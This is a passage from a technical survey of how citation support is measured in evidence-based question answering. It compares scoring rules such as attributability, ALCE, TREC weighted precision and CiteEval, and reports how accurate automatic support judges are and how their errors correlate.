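| 2 | B | unsupported: it adds a figure that B lacks |
| 3 | none, although A contains the statement | format error |
| 4 | A | supported |

The answer has one unsupported sentence and one format error, so its attributability is $1 - (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$. Its source quality is 1 because it cites only A and B.

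If sentence 4 cited C instead, and C supported it, source quality would fall to 0, but attributability would stay at 0.5, because the judges don't consider whether a source is relevant to the question. In an extreme case, a model might answer the question about yellow leaves with one sentence: "The best time to prune an apple tree is late winter, before the buds open (Marsh, 2011, p. 7)." This answer would score 1 for attributability and 0 for source quality.

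The opposite is just as easy to construct:

> Leaves turn yellow because frost damages them (Okafor, 2015, p. 12). In birches the yellow comes from chlorophyll (Lindgren, 2018, p. 40).

Both sources are relevant, so source quality is 1. But Okafor's passage doesn't mention frost, and Lindgren's passage attributes the colour to carotenoids, so attributability is 0.

The two scores also diverge in real tests. GPT-4's source quality was much higher on the search-engine questions than on the synthetic ones, but its attributability was lower (60.34% compared with 86.28%). GPT-3.5, Llama and Zephyr showed the same pattern. On the search-engine questions, the models evidently had more trouble reporting the relevant sources correctly than picking them out.

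### What one number hides

In the worked example, the figure that B lacks costs as much as the missing reference. They are very different faults for a reader, who can find the missing source by looking through four short texts but may act on a figure that the model made up. For a single answer, the score can be written as a product that separates them:

$$Attr^{A} = \frac{|A| - |A_{format}|}{|A|} \times \frac{|A_{en}|}{|A| - |A_{format}|}$$

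The left factor is the share of sentences with a valid reference, and the right factor is the share of those sentences that the cited source supports. In the example they are 3/4 and 2/3, which gives a score of 0.5. An answer would also score 0.5 if every sentence had a valid reference but only half were supported, or if only half had a valid reference but all of those were supported.

Counting only the sentences with a valid reference can reverse a ranking. On ChatReport, GPT-4 had an attributability of 61.22% and GPT-3.5 had 46.73%, but GPT-3.5 did better when Schimanski and colleagues left out sentences without a valid reference. So GPT-4's advantage lay in its formatting. This matters to someone choosing a model to summarize company reports, because formatting is probably easier to fix than weak support. The researchers report this comparison only as a side result, to check whether training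 improves more than the format. *Cite Before You Speak* (2025), on shopping assistants, reports the share of sentences with a citation and the share of correct citations separately.

Zhang and colleagues show that breaking down a score can reveal why a model did poorly. They gave 14 models 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and required a word-for-word quotation after every claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully supported 24.9% of its claims with a quotation, and Kimi K3 fully supported 33.1%. Both results are poor, but for different reasons. Haiku left a quarter of its claims without a citation and often misquoted, so only 56.5% of its claims had an accurate quotation. Kimi quoted accurately for 97.9% of its claims, but most of its quotations didn't cover everything in the claim.

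Most of the claims in that study that were not fully supported were partly supported. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation included the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the week. Quotations fully supported 37.1% of Opus's claims and at least partly supported 97.7%. Across all models, quotations contradicted only 2 of the 7,049 claims that had an accurate quotation.

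Attributability gives no credit for partial support, so the sentence about aspirin would score the same as one with no basis. That is strict, but a doctor might act on a detail like the week. Opus would probably do better under attributability, however, because the judges read the whole source instead of a quotation. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that Opus had read, they found the missing evidence for many of the partly supported claims, which raised the share of supported claims to 85.1%.

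Strictness also makes the score depend on how a model divides its text into sentences. A sentence that makes three claims fails if the source lacks one of them, but the same claims in three sentences would score two thirds. Quotations fully supported 59.3% of Opus's quoted claims under 25 words long and 28.1% of those with 35 or more. Sentences in the synthetic training answers average about 27 words, so length probably affects attributability too. A model can also raise its score by padding its answer. If the answer in the worked example had four more sentences that repeated facts from A, each with a correct citation, its attributability would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

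The score also doesn't account for how important each sentence is. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar average, a standard measure of factual accuracy that splits a text into small claims and computes the share that trusted documents support. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then falsify the most important fact in each answer. In the answer about Geronimo's tribe, for example, it changed Apache to Sioux. On questions with a single correct answer, the average score fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When they counted only the claims that were vital to the question, it fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

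Those answers contained about 22 small claims each, so one error made little difference to the score. In a four-sentence answer, a false central claim lowers the score by a noticeable 25 points, but so does an unsupported aside. Schreieder and colleagues mention a measure that weights sentences by their length in words, but this would give the main point even less weight when it is short, as in "There are eight planets."

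Some sentences arguably need no citation. Xu and colleagues had annotators identify the basis of each statement in 1,200 answers by four models. The annotators traced 87.0% of statements to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier parts of the same answer (such as the result of a calculation), 0.6% to the user's question, and 3.1% to parametric knowledge. Xu and colleagues score only the statements based on retrieved passages. Under attributability, a sentence that only introduces the answer or honestly says that the sources give no date counts as a format error if it has no reference.

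Exempting such sentences would be fairer, but someone would have to decide which ones qualify. Exempting everything based on parametric knowledge, as Xu and colleagues do, would also undermine evidence-based question answering, because the user has asked for an answer from the sources alone.

### How fine the judgement can be

It can be hard to tell whether a source supports a sentence, even when the sentence is complete and the source is the right one. Schimanski and colleagues had people check 300 sentence-source pairs from their filtered training data, all of which had passed both automatic judges. They print two pairs that were hard to judge.

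In one pair, the source divides the main organs of the digestive system into the gastrointestinal tract (mouth, esophagus, stomach, small intestine and large intestine) and the accessory organs (including the liver, gallbladder and pancreas). The answer lists only the first group and says these "are" the main organs. Both annotators rejected it because it presents one group as the full list. Every organ it names is in the source, which may be why the automatic judges did not flag the error.

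The other pair is about working capital, the money a company has available for its daily business. The source refers to its components, "namely accounts receivable, inventory, and accounts payable", and the answer says they "include" these three. One annotator accepted this, but the other objected that "namely" introduces a complete list while "include" suggests there may be more.

By the definition of entailment, the annotator who accepted the sentence has the better case, because if the components are exactly these three, then they include these three. The objection is that "include" hints at other components, but an ordinary reader would probably not notice this. The sentence about digestion would also have been supported if it had used "include", since the source entails that the main organs include the mouth, esophagus, stomach and intestines.

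## Other ways to count supported sentences and useful citations

Answer attributability allows one source per sentence and marks each sentence as supported or unsupported. Most other measures allow several sources per sentence, so they also assess whether each citation is useful. They therefore come in pairs, with citation recall measuring the share of sentences that are supported and citation precision measuring the share of citations that are useful.

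### Joining the cited passages

The best-known pair of measures comes from ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). ALCE gives systems a collection of Wikipedia or web text, cut into 100-word passages, and lets them cite up to three passages per sentence. To compute recall, a program joins the passages that a sentence cites, and a judge model decides whether the joined text entails the sentence. The sentence scores 1 if the text entails it and 0 otherwise, including when it has no citation. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

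Precision is an average over citations. Write $\phi(T, s) = 1$ if the text $T$ entails the sentence $s$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $C$ be all the passages that $s$ cites. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence on its own and the other citations are enough to support the sentence without it. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

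Suppose a sentence gives the total length of the three *Lord of the Rings* films and cites three passages, each stating the length of a different film. Together the passages entail the total, so recall is 1. No passage is enough alone, but removing any one would leave the total unsupported, so all three citations score 1 for precision.

Now suppose that two of the passages both give the lengths of the first two films, and the third passage gives the length of the last. The sentence is still supported if either duplicate is removed, so ALCE counts both as irrelevant, and precision falls to 1/3. Yet removing both would leave the sentence unsupported. This happens because the judge can output only yes or no, so it can't mark a passage as supporting part of a sentence. Gao and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support, with poor results.

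Human annotators can do better. In the 2023 study of search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, they could also label a citation as partly supporting its sentence. A partly supporting citation counted as precise if the sentence's citations fully supported it together but no single citation did. All three film citations are precise by this rule.

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, kept the yes/no judge but changed the rule. They count a citation as relevant if it supports the sentence alone, or if some set of the other citations supports the sentence only when it is added. Both duplicates now pass, since each completes the total together with the passage on the last film. On the ELI5 questions, GPT-3.5's precision rose from 24.9 under ALCE's rule to 47.2 under the new one, moving it from last to third among seven models.

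The new definition may not account for all of that jump. Any citation that ALCE accepts should also pass the new test, so precision should never fall. But on another dataset, precision fell from 79.8 to 75.9 for a fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, so the two calculations must also differ in some other way.

A system can score high on both ALCE citation measures by copying text from a retrieved passage and citing it. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that passage, citation recall and precision were both 98.7 on ASQA. But these answers contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's. ALCE therefore also scores correctness and fluency.

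### Half marks for partial support

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations organized by the US standards institute NIST, gives credit for partial support. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the scheme. A judge compares a sentence with a cited passage and chooses full support (1 point), partial support (0.5) or no support (0). The points go into two scores:

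$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{\text{total points}}{\text{citations judged}}, \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{total points}}{\text{sentences in the answer}}$$

A sentence without a citation earns no points. It lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged.

Giving half marks for partial support makes a large difference because partial support is common. People chose full support in 41% of the 6,742 judgements they made from scratch, partial support in 25% and no support in 35%. Counting only full support would give an overall score of 41%, while half marks raise it to 53%.

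Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the judges checked only the first because Thakur and colleagues had a limited budget and preferred to cover more questions. The problem with sentences that combine sources therefore returns, since the first of the three film passages can earn at most half a point. Recall also equals precision multiplied by the share of sentences with a citation. One entry scored 0.698 for precision and 0.445 for recall, so roughly a third of its sentences must have had no citation.

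The 2025 track kept both the weights and the limit to the first citation, as Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. The 2026 rules allow up to three citations per sentence, with the strongest first.

A system can raise precision without supporting its sentences any better. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) had a language model delete every citation that gave its sentence no support. By their own approximation of the scores, precision on their development questions rose from 0.725 to 0.926, while recall stayed at 0.731. A sentence whose only citation is useless gets 0 for recall whether or not the citation is deleted. Deleting useless citations saves readers time, but they still can't check the 1,948 of 8,003 sentences in the submitted answers that had no citation.

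### One answer under several rules

The four-sentence answer from the section on attributability shows how much the results of these rules can differ. Sentences 1 and 4 cite source A, which supports them. Sentence 2 cites source B but adds a figure that is not in B. Sentence 3 has no citation, although A contains the statement.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer attributability | 2/4 | 0.50 |
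| ALCE citation recall | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| ALCE citation precision | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| TREC weighted recall, if B partly supports sentence 2 | 2.5/4 | 0.63 |
| TREC weighted precision, on the same assumption | 2.5/3 | 0.83 |
| Share supported, if a citation covers earlier uncited sentences | 3/4 | 0.75 |

The last rule comes from Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, a study of AI research agents that write long reports. If a passage ends with a citation, they apply that citation to all the uncited sentences before it, because models often use one reference for several related claims. The citation in sentence 4 therefore also covers sentence 3, which A supports.

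People often cite this way too, so the rule is reasonable for reports. But it makes the score depend on the order of the sentences. If sentence 3 came last, no later citation would cover it. Onweller and colleagues check only claims that have a citation, so they would not count sentence 3, and the score would be 2/3.

The same answer can therefore score from 0.50 to 0.83, depending on the rule. If one system scores 80% on TREC's weighted precision and another scores 55% on attributability, those figures don't show which one supports its sentences better. A fair comparison must use the same rule, judge and questions for both systems.

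The ALCE scores are the easiest to relate to attributability. When no sentence cites more than one source, ALCE's recall equals attributability for any answer with at least one citation. Precision is then the share of cited sentences that are supported by their source, because a citation can be irrelevant only if the sentence has others that could replace it.

### Relevant to the question or to the sentence

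Source quality and ALCE's precision both penalize irrelevant citations, but relevance depends on the question in source quality, and on the citing sentence and its other citations in ALCE.

If the sentence about carotenoids in birch leaves cited both Lindgren and Okafor, ALCE would count Okafor as irrelevant, because Okafor's passage doesn't mention carotenoids and Lindgren's supports the sentence on its own. Source quality would still be 1, since both passages help to explain why leaves turn yellow. A correctly cited sentence about pruning apple trees has perfect precision in ALCE but a source quality of 0. A model can therefore have high precision even if it used the distracting sources in its prompt.

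Neither measure shows whether the model left out useful sources. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measures this with a score called citation thoroughness. *DeepTRACE* finds every pair of a statement and a source that supports it, then computes the share of those pairs that the answer cites. An answer with four accurate citations out of ten possible ones scores 0.4. This score would be a poor fit for evidence-based question answering, where a sentence may cite only one source even if three support it.

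*Citation Failure* (2025) measures how much of the evidence a model cites, but only for questions that the model answered correctly. This separates failures to cite from failures to answer. It also counts only the first few citations, so a model can't raise its score by citing everything.

### Sentences that need no citation

Gao and colleagues found that almost every sentence in their answers needed a citation, so ALCE requires one for every sentence. Later schemes make exceptions. In *LongCite* (2024), Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested models on questions about long documents and gave uncited sentences full marks for recall if they only introduce, connect or summarize. They used GPT-4o to identify these sentences. Qian and colleagues instead leave an uncited sentence out of the average if the passages in the prompt, taken together, don't entail it.

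How a measure counts sentences without citations can affect the score more than the quality of the citations does. For example, an answer might have ten sentences. Six only connect the others and have no citations. The other four cite sources, which support two of the four. The answer scores 0.8 if the connecting sentences get full marks, 0.5 if they are left out, and 0.2 under attributability, which counts them as unsupported.

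A serious weakness of Qian and colleagues' rule is that it excludes invented facts from the score if they have no citation. They meant the rule for transitions and common knowledge, but no passage entails an invented fact either. For example, the rule would exclude "A hard frost can end the display early", from the bad answer about autumn leaves.

Xu and colleagues suspect that giving full marks to connecting sentences inflated the results in *LongCite*. In that study, its 8-billion-parameter model, trained to cite, reached a citation F1 of 72.0, ahead of GPT-4o with 65.6. When Xu and colleagues scored both models with their own method, CiteEval, GPT-4o got 0.898 and the smaller model got 0.559. The smaller model wrote much longer answers and left 45% of its statements uncited. The two studies also used different questions, so the scoring may not explain the whole reversal.

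### Rating citations by how they could be improved

CiteEval evaluates citations by how they should be edited, rather than by whether the cited passages entail the statement. For each statement based on the retrieved passages, Xu and colleagues' annotators could delete a citation as misleading, substandard or redundant, or add one that provided missing evidence, more detail or a more credible source. They then rated the citations from 1 to 5.

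Unlike ALCE's judge, the annotators saw all the retrieved passages, including those the answer didn't cite. This matters when a citation supports its statement but a better one was available. In Xu and colleagues' example, a statement about inertia cites the script of a science-fiction film. ALCE would give the citation full marks, while an annotator using CiteEval could replace the script with a physics book. A partly supporting citation can also get some credit if the model had nothing better to cite.

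In the automatic version, GPT-4o proposes the edits, and the score combines two ratings. GPT-4o gives one directly, and the other is computed from the types of edit, using weights fitted to the human ratings. These weights penalize missing citations more than superfluous ones, whereas source quality penalizes superfluous citations more.

Xu and colleagues report each result twice, once for all statements that need a citation and once for only those that have one. The second score suits commercial search engines, whose users see only the cited sources. Even within this one method, which model scores higher depends on whether uncited statements count. Llama-3-70b led GPT-4o by 0.909 to 0.898 on the first score, but GPT-4o led by 0.949 to 0.926 on the second.

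### Sentences, claims and quotations

Some schemes score each claim in a sentence separately. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) divides sentences into smaller claims and averages how strongly the cited documents support each one. ALiiCE, a method described in the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), splits a sentence by its grammar and computes recall and precision for each claim. The sentence about aspirin in pregnancy would get credit for the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not for the week. These schemes need a rule for what counts as one claim, and splitting sentences more finely will change the score for the same answer.

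A model may also have to cite particular quotations rather than whole sources. A scorer can compare these with a list of expected quotations, but the same fact may appear in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined this problem in long documents with text and images. Giving credit for other quotations that support the same fact reversed the order of about a tenth of the pairs among 65 competitive systems. Many of the overlooked quotations were text passages that repeated what an image showed, or images that repeated what the text said.

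### How much text a citation should cover

Many benchmarks require single-sentence citations, which seem easier to check than longer ones. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this requirement makes models cite worse. They gave four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, 585 questions about long documents. Each model saw the whole document, divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and cited chunks by number. The researchers then grouped the resulting statements by how many sentences they cited in total and compared chunk sizes only within each group, because larger chunks would otherwise have had an advantage from containing more text.

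Citation F1 was highest with chunks of four to eight sentences in 12 of 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, and with chunks of 16 or 32 in the other four. It was never highest at the smallest size available. For statements citing 8 to 15 sentences, Llama-70B scored 0.372 with single sentences and 0.667 with chunks of eight. Moving from single sentences to each model's best size had little effect on answer correctness, changing it by −2.3% to +4.4%.

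Chunk size also changed which model scored highest. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B scored 0.536 with two-sentence chunks, ahead of Llama-70B (0.398) and the 120-billion-parameter model (0.393). With four-sentence chunks, both larger models scored higher than Llama-8B.

However, part of the advantage of larger chunks comes from the scoring, which counts a chunk as relevant if anything in it supports the statement. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences that together support its statement, but only three of them are relevant. If the sentences are cited separately, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.55. If they are cited as one chunk, precision and F1 are both 1, even though the reader has the same text to check.

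Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't depend on how the text is divided, and that it also usually fell at the largest chunk size. This is good evidence against very large chunks, but it doesn't show that the low scores for single sentences are real. For the 120-billion-parameter model, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks, so precision clearly accounts for much of the difference in scores.

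Grouping statements by the number of sentences they cite may also have compared easy statements with hard ones. When the model cites chunks of eight sentences, a single citation puts a statement in the group citing 8 to 15 sentences. When it cites single sentences, it must cite at least eight, which it probably does mostly for complicated claims. Llama-70B produced 1,077 statements in this group with chunks and only 339 with single sentences.

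In a simpler test that avoids this second problem, Wang and colleagues used half the questions to choose the best chunk size for each dataset, then applied it to the other half. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences, depending on the model. The best size also varied with the task. For Llama-70B, it was four sentences on questions that combine separate facts and 16 on summaries of government reports, in the group citing 16 to 31 sentences. *L-CiteEval* (2024), an earlier benchmark, had assumed the opposite and used small chunks for summaries.

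Sources in Schimanski and colleagues' training data for evidence-based question answering average about 112 words, or around five or six sentences, which is within the range where the models usually did best. Wang and colleagues did not measure how long readers take to check citations or how often they succeed, so it is unknown whether passages of this length are also the easiest to check. When Wang and colleagues labelled 200 statements themselves, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences to judge a claim. With chunks of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part.

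## The automatic judges that decide whether a source supports a sentence

Automatic judges label whether each source supports the sentence it is paired with. The attributability score is calculated by counting these labels, so any wrong label directly affects it.

People can do this job, but they are expensive. Yue and colleagues put the cost at about one dollar per example for human annotation in the 2023 study of generative search engines. At that price, checking one model's four-sentence answers to the 539 synthetic test questions would cost over $2,000. Researchers therefore use language models. A general model such as GPT-4 can do the job if prompted with the sentence, the source and an instruction to decide whether the source supports the sentence. A smaller model usually needs further training on thousands of labelled pairs, but is then much cheaper to run.

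### TRUE and AttrScore

Honovich and colleagues released TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5, in 2022. Its training data comes from natural language inference, an older task in which a program reads two short texts and decides whether the first entails the second. Bohnet and colleagues used an entailment model to judge support, and ALCE does too.

Yue and colleagues call their judges AttrScore. These include the two Flan-T5 models behind the attributability score. The labels are attributable, extrapolatory (the source has too little information) and contradictory. The training set has about 64,000 examples, with 20,000 each from question answering, fact-checking and natural language inference, and 3,800 from summarization. Yue and colleagues converted existing labels for most of these datasets, but the question-answering data contained only correct answers, so they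 had to simulate the errors.

In one item, the question is which apostle had a thorn in his side. The answer is Paul, and a Wikipedia passage on the phrase "thorn in the flesh" supports it. To create a contradiction, a program either changes the answer to Phillip or changes Paul to John in the passage. To create an extrapolatory example, it replaces the passage with a similar-looking one that lacks the answer, in this case an article on the Old English letter thorn.

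These errors are cruder than most errors in real answers, where a typical unsupported sentence is mostly right but adds a detail. Some of the labels are also wrong. Yue and colleagues checked 50 simulated test examples by hand and found that 84% matched their label. They made the training examples in the same way, so those probably contain similar mistakes.

For a more realistic test, they labelled 242 statements from Microsoft's New Bing by hand. The table gives the F1 score for each label and the overall accuracy:

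| Judge | Attributable | Extrapolatory | Contradictory | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 77.7 | 80.0 | 44.4 | 75.2 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 81.6 | 76.9 | 38.9 | 72.7 |
| ChatGPT | 61.2 | 53.3 | 20.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4 | 87.3 | 89.6 | 45.0 | 85.1 |

The larger Flan-T5 judge was no better than the smaller one, although their accuracy differed by only about six statements. GPT-4 did best, but Yue and colleagues warn that this result might be biased because New Bing also ran on GPT-4.

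All the judges were poor at recognising contradictions, which they most often mistook for support. This error affects attributability scores, whereas mistaking a contradiction for an extrapolation would not, because attributability counts both as unsupported. The error matters less if the system being tested rarely contradicts its sources, as in the medical answers that Zhang and colleagues studied.

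### How many unsupported claims pass

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven hand-labelled datasets into one test of support judges. It reduced the labels to two, counting partial support as no support, and included equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. After further training on 13,000 of these examples, GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of only about 80%.

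The hardest part was ExpertQA, where specialists in 32 fields had written the questions and checked the answers. Here the smaller AttrScore judge wrongly passed claims in 32.4% of all cases. Since only half the claims were unsupported, it passed about 65% of those. The false passes on search-engine answers mentioned earlier, 27.3% of all cases, come from the same benchmark and likewise mean that about 55% of the unsupported claims got through. Doubling the published figures in this way gives the following error rates:

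| Dataset | AttrScore 3B: unsupported claims passed | AttrScore 3B: supported claims rejected | TRUE: unsupported claims passed | TRUE: supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 65% | 19% | 36% | 55% |
| Search-engine answers | 55% | 13% | 32% | 31% |
| Long explanations (LFQA) | 43% | 13% | 2% | 36% |
| Answers with one Wikipedia paragraph | 33% | 5% | 16% | 14% |

AttrScore erred mostly by accepting unsupported claims, while TRUE was stricter and often rejected supported ones. Both did better on the last two datasets, where the evidence is less than a third as long as in ExpertQA. Schimanski and colleagues also use short sources, so the judges' error rates on their task are probably lower than on ExpertQA.

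Errors of this size can hide real differences between systems. Suppose that a share $t$ of a system's sentences is truly supported, and that a judge passes a share $f$ of the unsupported sentences and rejects a share $r$ of the supported ones. The measured score is then

$$t(1 - r) + (1 - t)f$$

At its ExpertQA error rates, the AttrScore judge would give 73% to a system whose sources support 50% of its sentences and 78% to one whose sources support 80%, reducing a 30-point gap to 5 points. At its error rates on the Wikipedia answers, it would give the two systems 64% and 83%, so the better one would still be clearly ahead.

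### Judges that make the same mistakes

Attributability requires two judges to pass a sentence, which should reduce the number of false passes. Li and colleagues did not test the larger AttrScore judge, so their results don't show how well the pair works. That depends on how often the two judges err on the same sentences. If each passes a share $f$ of the unsupported sentences, and $\varphi$ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), both pass a share of

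$$f^2 + \varphi f(1 - f)$$

If each judge passes 20% of unsupported sentences ($f = 20\%$) and their errors have a correlation of 0.44, both judges pass 11% of those sentences, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. If each judge passes 65%, as the smaller one did on ExpertQA, both pass 52% at the same correlation.

A correlation of 0.44 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it between the errors of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of one model, on an entailment task. Kohli gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of texts that 100 people each had labelled. The average correlation between two models was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

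$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\bar{\varphi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones, and by the same formula two judges are equivalent to about 1.4. When all nine models gave the same label, that label differed from the annotators' majority label in 9.1% of cases. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of cases.

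Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since the strongest correlation was between a Claude and a Gemini model. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss in choosing the better of two answers, where ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

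The two Flan-T5 judges learned from the same wrong labels, so their errors could be even more strongly correlated than those of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

### What the judges get wrong

Li and colleagues read 321 wrong verdicts that GPT-3.5 had given with explanations. Two thirds of the errors came from missing or misreading a detail. In one case, the claim was that a man had been an important Party member "but became a traitor". According to the evidence, he seemed to have been a Party leader who fell out of favour with the regime. GPT-3.5 treated falling out of favour as the same thing as becoming a traitor, and judged the claim to be supported.

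Automatic judges also sometimes reject a statement that the source supports. Yue and colleagues describe a statement that the publisher of the video game GTA 6 had not officially announced a release date. The source mentioned rumours of a date but added that there was "no official confirmation". GPT-4 rejected the statement because the source contained no announcement from the publisher.

Judges also accept numbers that are close but wrong. Bing gave the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as \$131,930, and the cited page gave \$132,147. GPT-4 accepted the statement as supported because the figures were "very close", while the annotators labelled it contradictory. A difference of \$217 wouldn't matter to a job applicant, but a judge that tolerates it may also tolerate a small difference in a drug dose. Yue and colleagues attribute 13.9% of GPT-4's errors to problems of this kind,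 which is about five of roughly 36 errors.

About 27% of the errors that Li and colleagues studied arose because the annotators could look at a whole web page, while the judge got only an excerpt. One example is the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the excerpt, by 2026 Ireland will have been absent from the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". The annotators accepted the claim, but GPT-3.5 arrived at 1994 and rejected it. The excerpt does support the claim, at least for a reader who realises which finals it means, because 24 years before 2026 is 2002. Li and colleagues, however, think the claim cannot be established from the excerpt and suggest that the full page may have supported it.

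More context doesn't necessarily help a judge. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and the full answer along with each claim, which could have clarified pronouns. Its performance did not improve, partly because it began to reject claims that the evidence supported but that didn't answer the question. Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem either, because they mostly replaced false passes with false rejections.

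Another difficulty is evidence spread over several sources. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, built a benchmark called CAQA to test this. They started from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. For each question they extracted the facts that establish the answer. They then deleted a fact to create partial support, changed the answer to create a contradiction, or substituted unrelated facts. They used ChatGPT to turn the results into 161,174 examples, with the citations written in ordinary prose.

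Some answers need only one citation, but others need a chain, as when one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's place of birth. Without worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.69 on answers with one citation and 0.45 on chains. A 13-billion-parameter AttrScore judge fell from 0.56 to 0.41, but the open model Llama-3.1-70B scored about 0.55 on both. Schimanski and colleagues allow only one source per sentence, so this problem does not arise for their judges.

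The limit doesn't avoid partial support, and every judge without special training did badly on it. GPT-4's F1 for this label was 0.46. In one example, the answer states that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the citation lists Ledger among the film's stars without naming his role. Hu and colleagues found that judges often accept such claims because the same names and keywords appear in both texts.

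Models that Hu and colleagues trained on their own examples scored over 0.9. But one of these models scored only 0.38 on 215 hand-labelled answers from ALCE, hardly better than AttrScore's 0.36. It had apparently learned much more about how the benchmark's examples were made than about how to judge real citations.

### Small checkers in 2025 and 2026

The best-known successor to these judges is MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced in 2024. They showed that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at checking claims against documents. A later version with 7 billion parameters was trained on 14,000 existing entailment examples and 21,000 generated by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.

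Tang and colleagues also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven hand-labelled datasets with 29,320 test claims and a public leaderboard. It scores judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a judge passes and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A judge that passes everything, or guesses at random, scores 50.

*HalluGuard* (2025) lists results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives the leaderboard as of mid-November 2026. The leader was then nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs, which also publishes the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Like the next four models on the list, nimble-v4-max is a "decision model", which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

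| Dataset | GPT-4o, May 2024 | nimble-v4-max, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia (WiCE) | 78.5 | 87.1 |
| Answers from retrieved documents (RAGTruth) | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Search-engine answers (ClaimVerify) | 69.0 | 75.9 |
| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 68.1 | 67.6 |
| ExpertQA | 59.6 | 60.4 |
| Average of all eleven | 75.9 | 79.5 |

Small checkers have clearly improved on several datasets, including one made of the kind of answers that evidence-based question answering produces, but they have hardly improved on ExpertQA. The six best systems on ExpertQA score between 59.0 and 60.6, not far above guessing.

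The averages also don't show which mistakes a judge makes. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial decision models, which they don't name, on every claim. Both passed nearly 90% of the supported claims but caught only about two thirds of the unsupported ones. A general-purpose frontier model, which they tried on a tenth of the claims, judged 80% of each kind correctly. Its balanced accuracy was only one or two points higher, but it is a much better judge for measuring faithfulness because it let through a fifth of the unsupported claims, compared with about a third for the decision models.

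GauntletScore, the product that Hobbs and Hinson sell, combines all three models and scored 79.51, level with the leader. It reverses the rule of Schimanski and colleagues by counting evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Compared with the frontier model alone, it rejected fewer supported claims but missed more unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson prefer this because false alarms waste an expert's time and lead people to ignore the checker. That is a fair argument for a tool that helps reviewers, but it doesn't apply to a benchmark, where no reviewer has to deal with the false alarms.

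Their results also offer some support for using two judges. When both decision models were highly confident that a source supported a claim, they were right in 98.7% of 5,911 cases. However, these cases were only a fifth of the claims, presumably the easiest, and about 78% of all claims in the test were supported.

### Frontier models as judges

Recent frontier models can judge support very well when the evidence is short. Zhang and colleagues used deepseek-v4-flash to decide whether quotations supported medical claims, and had two people label 70 cases independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The model agreed with each person (0.86 and 0.81) about as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.85).

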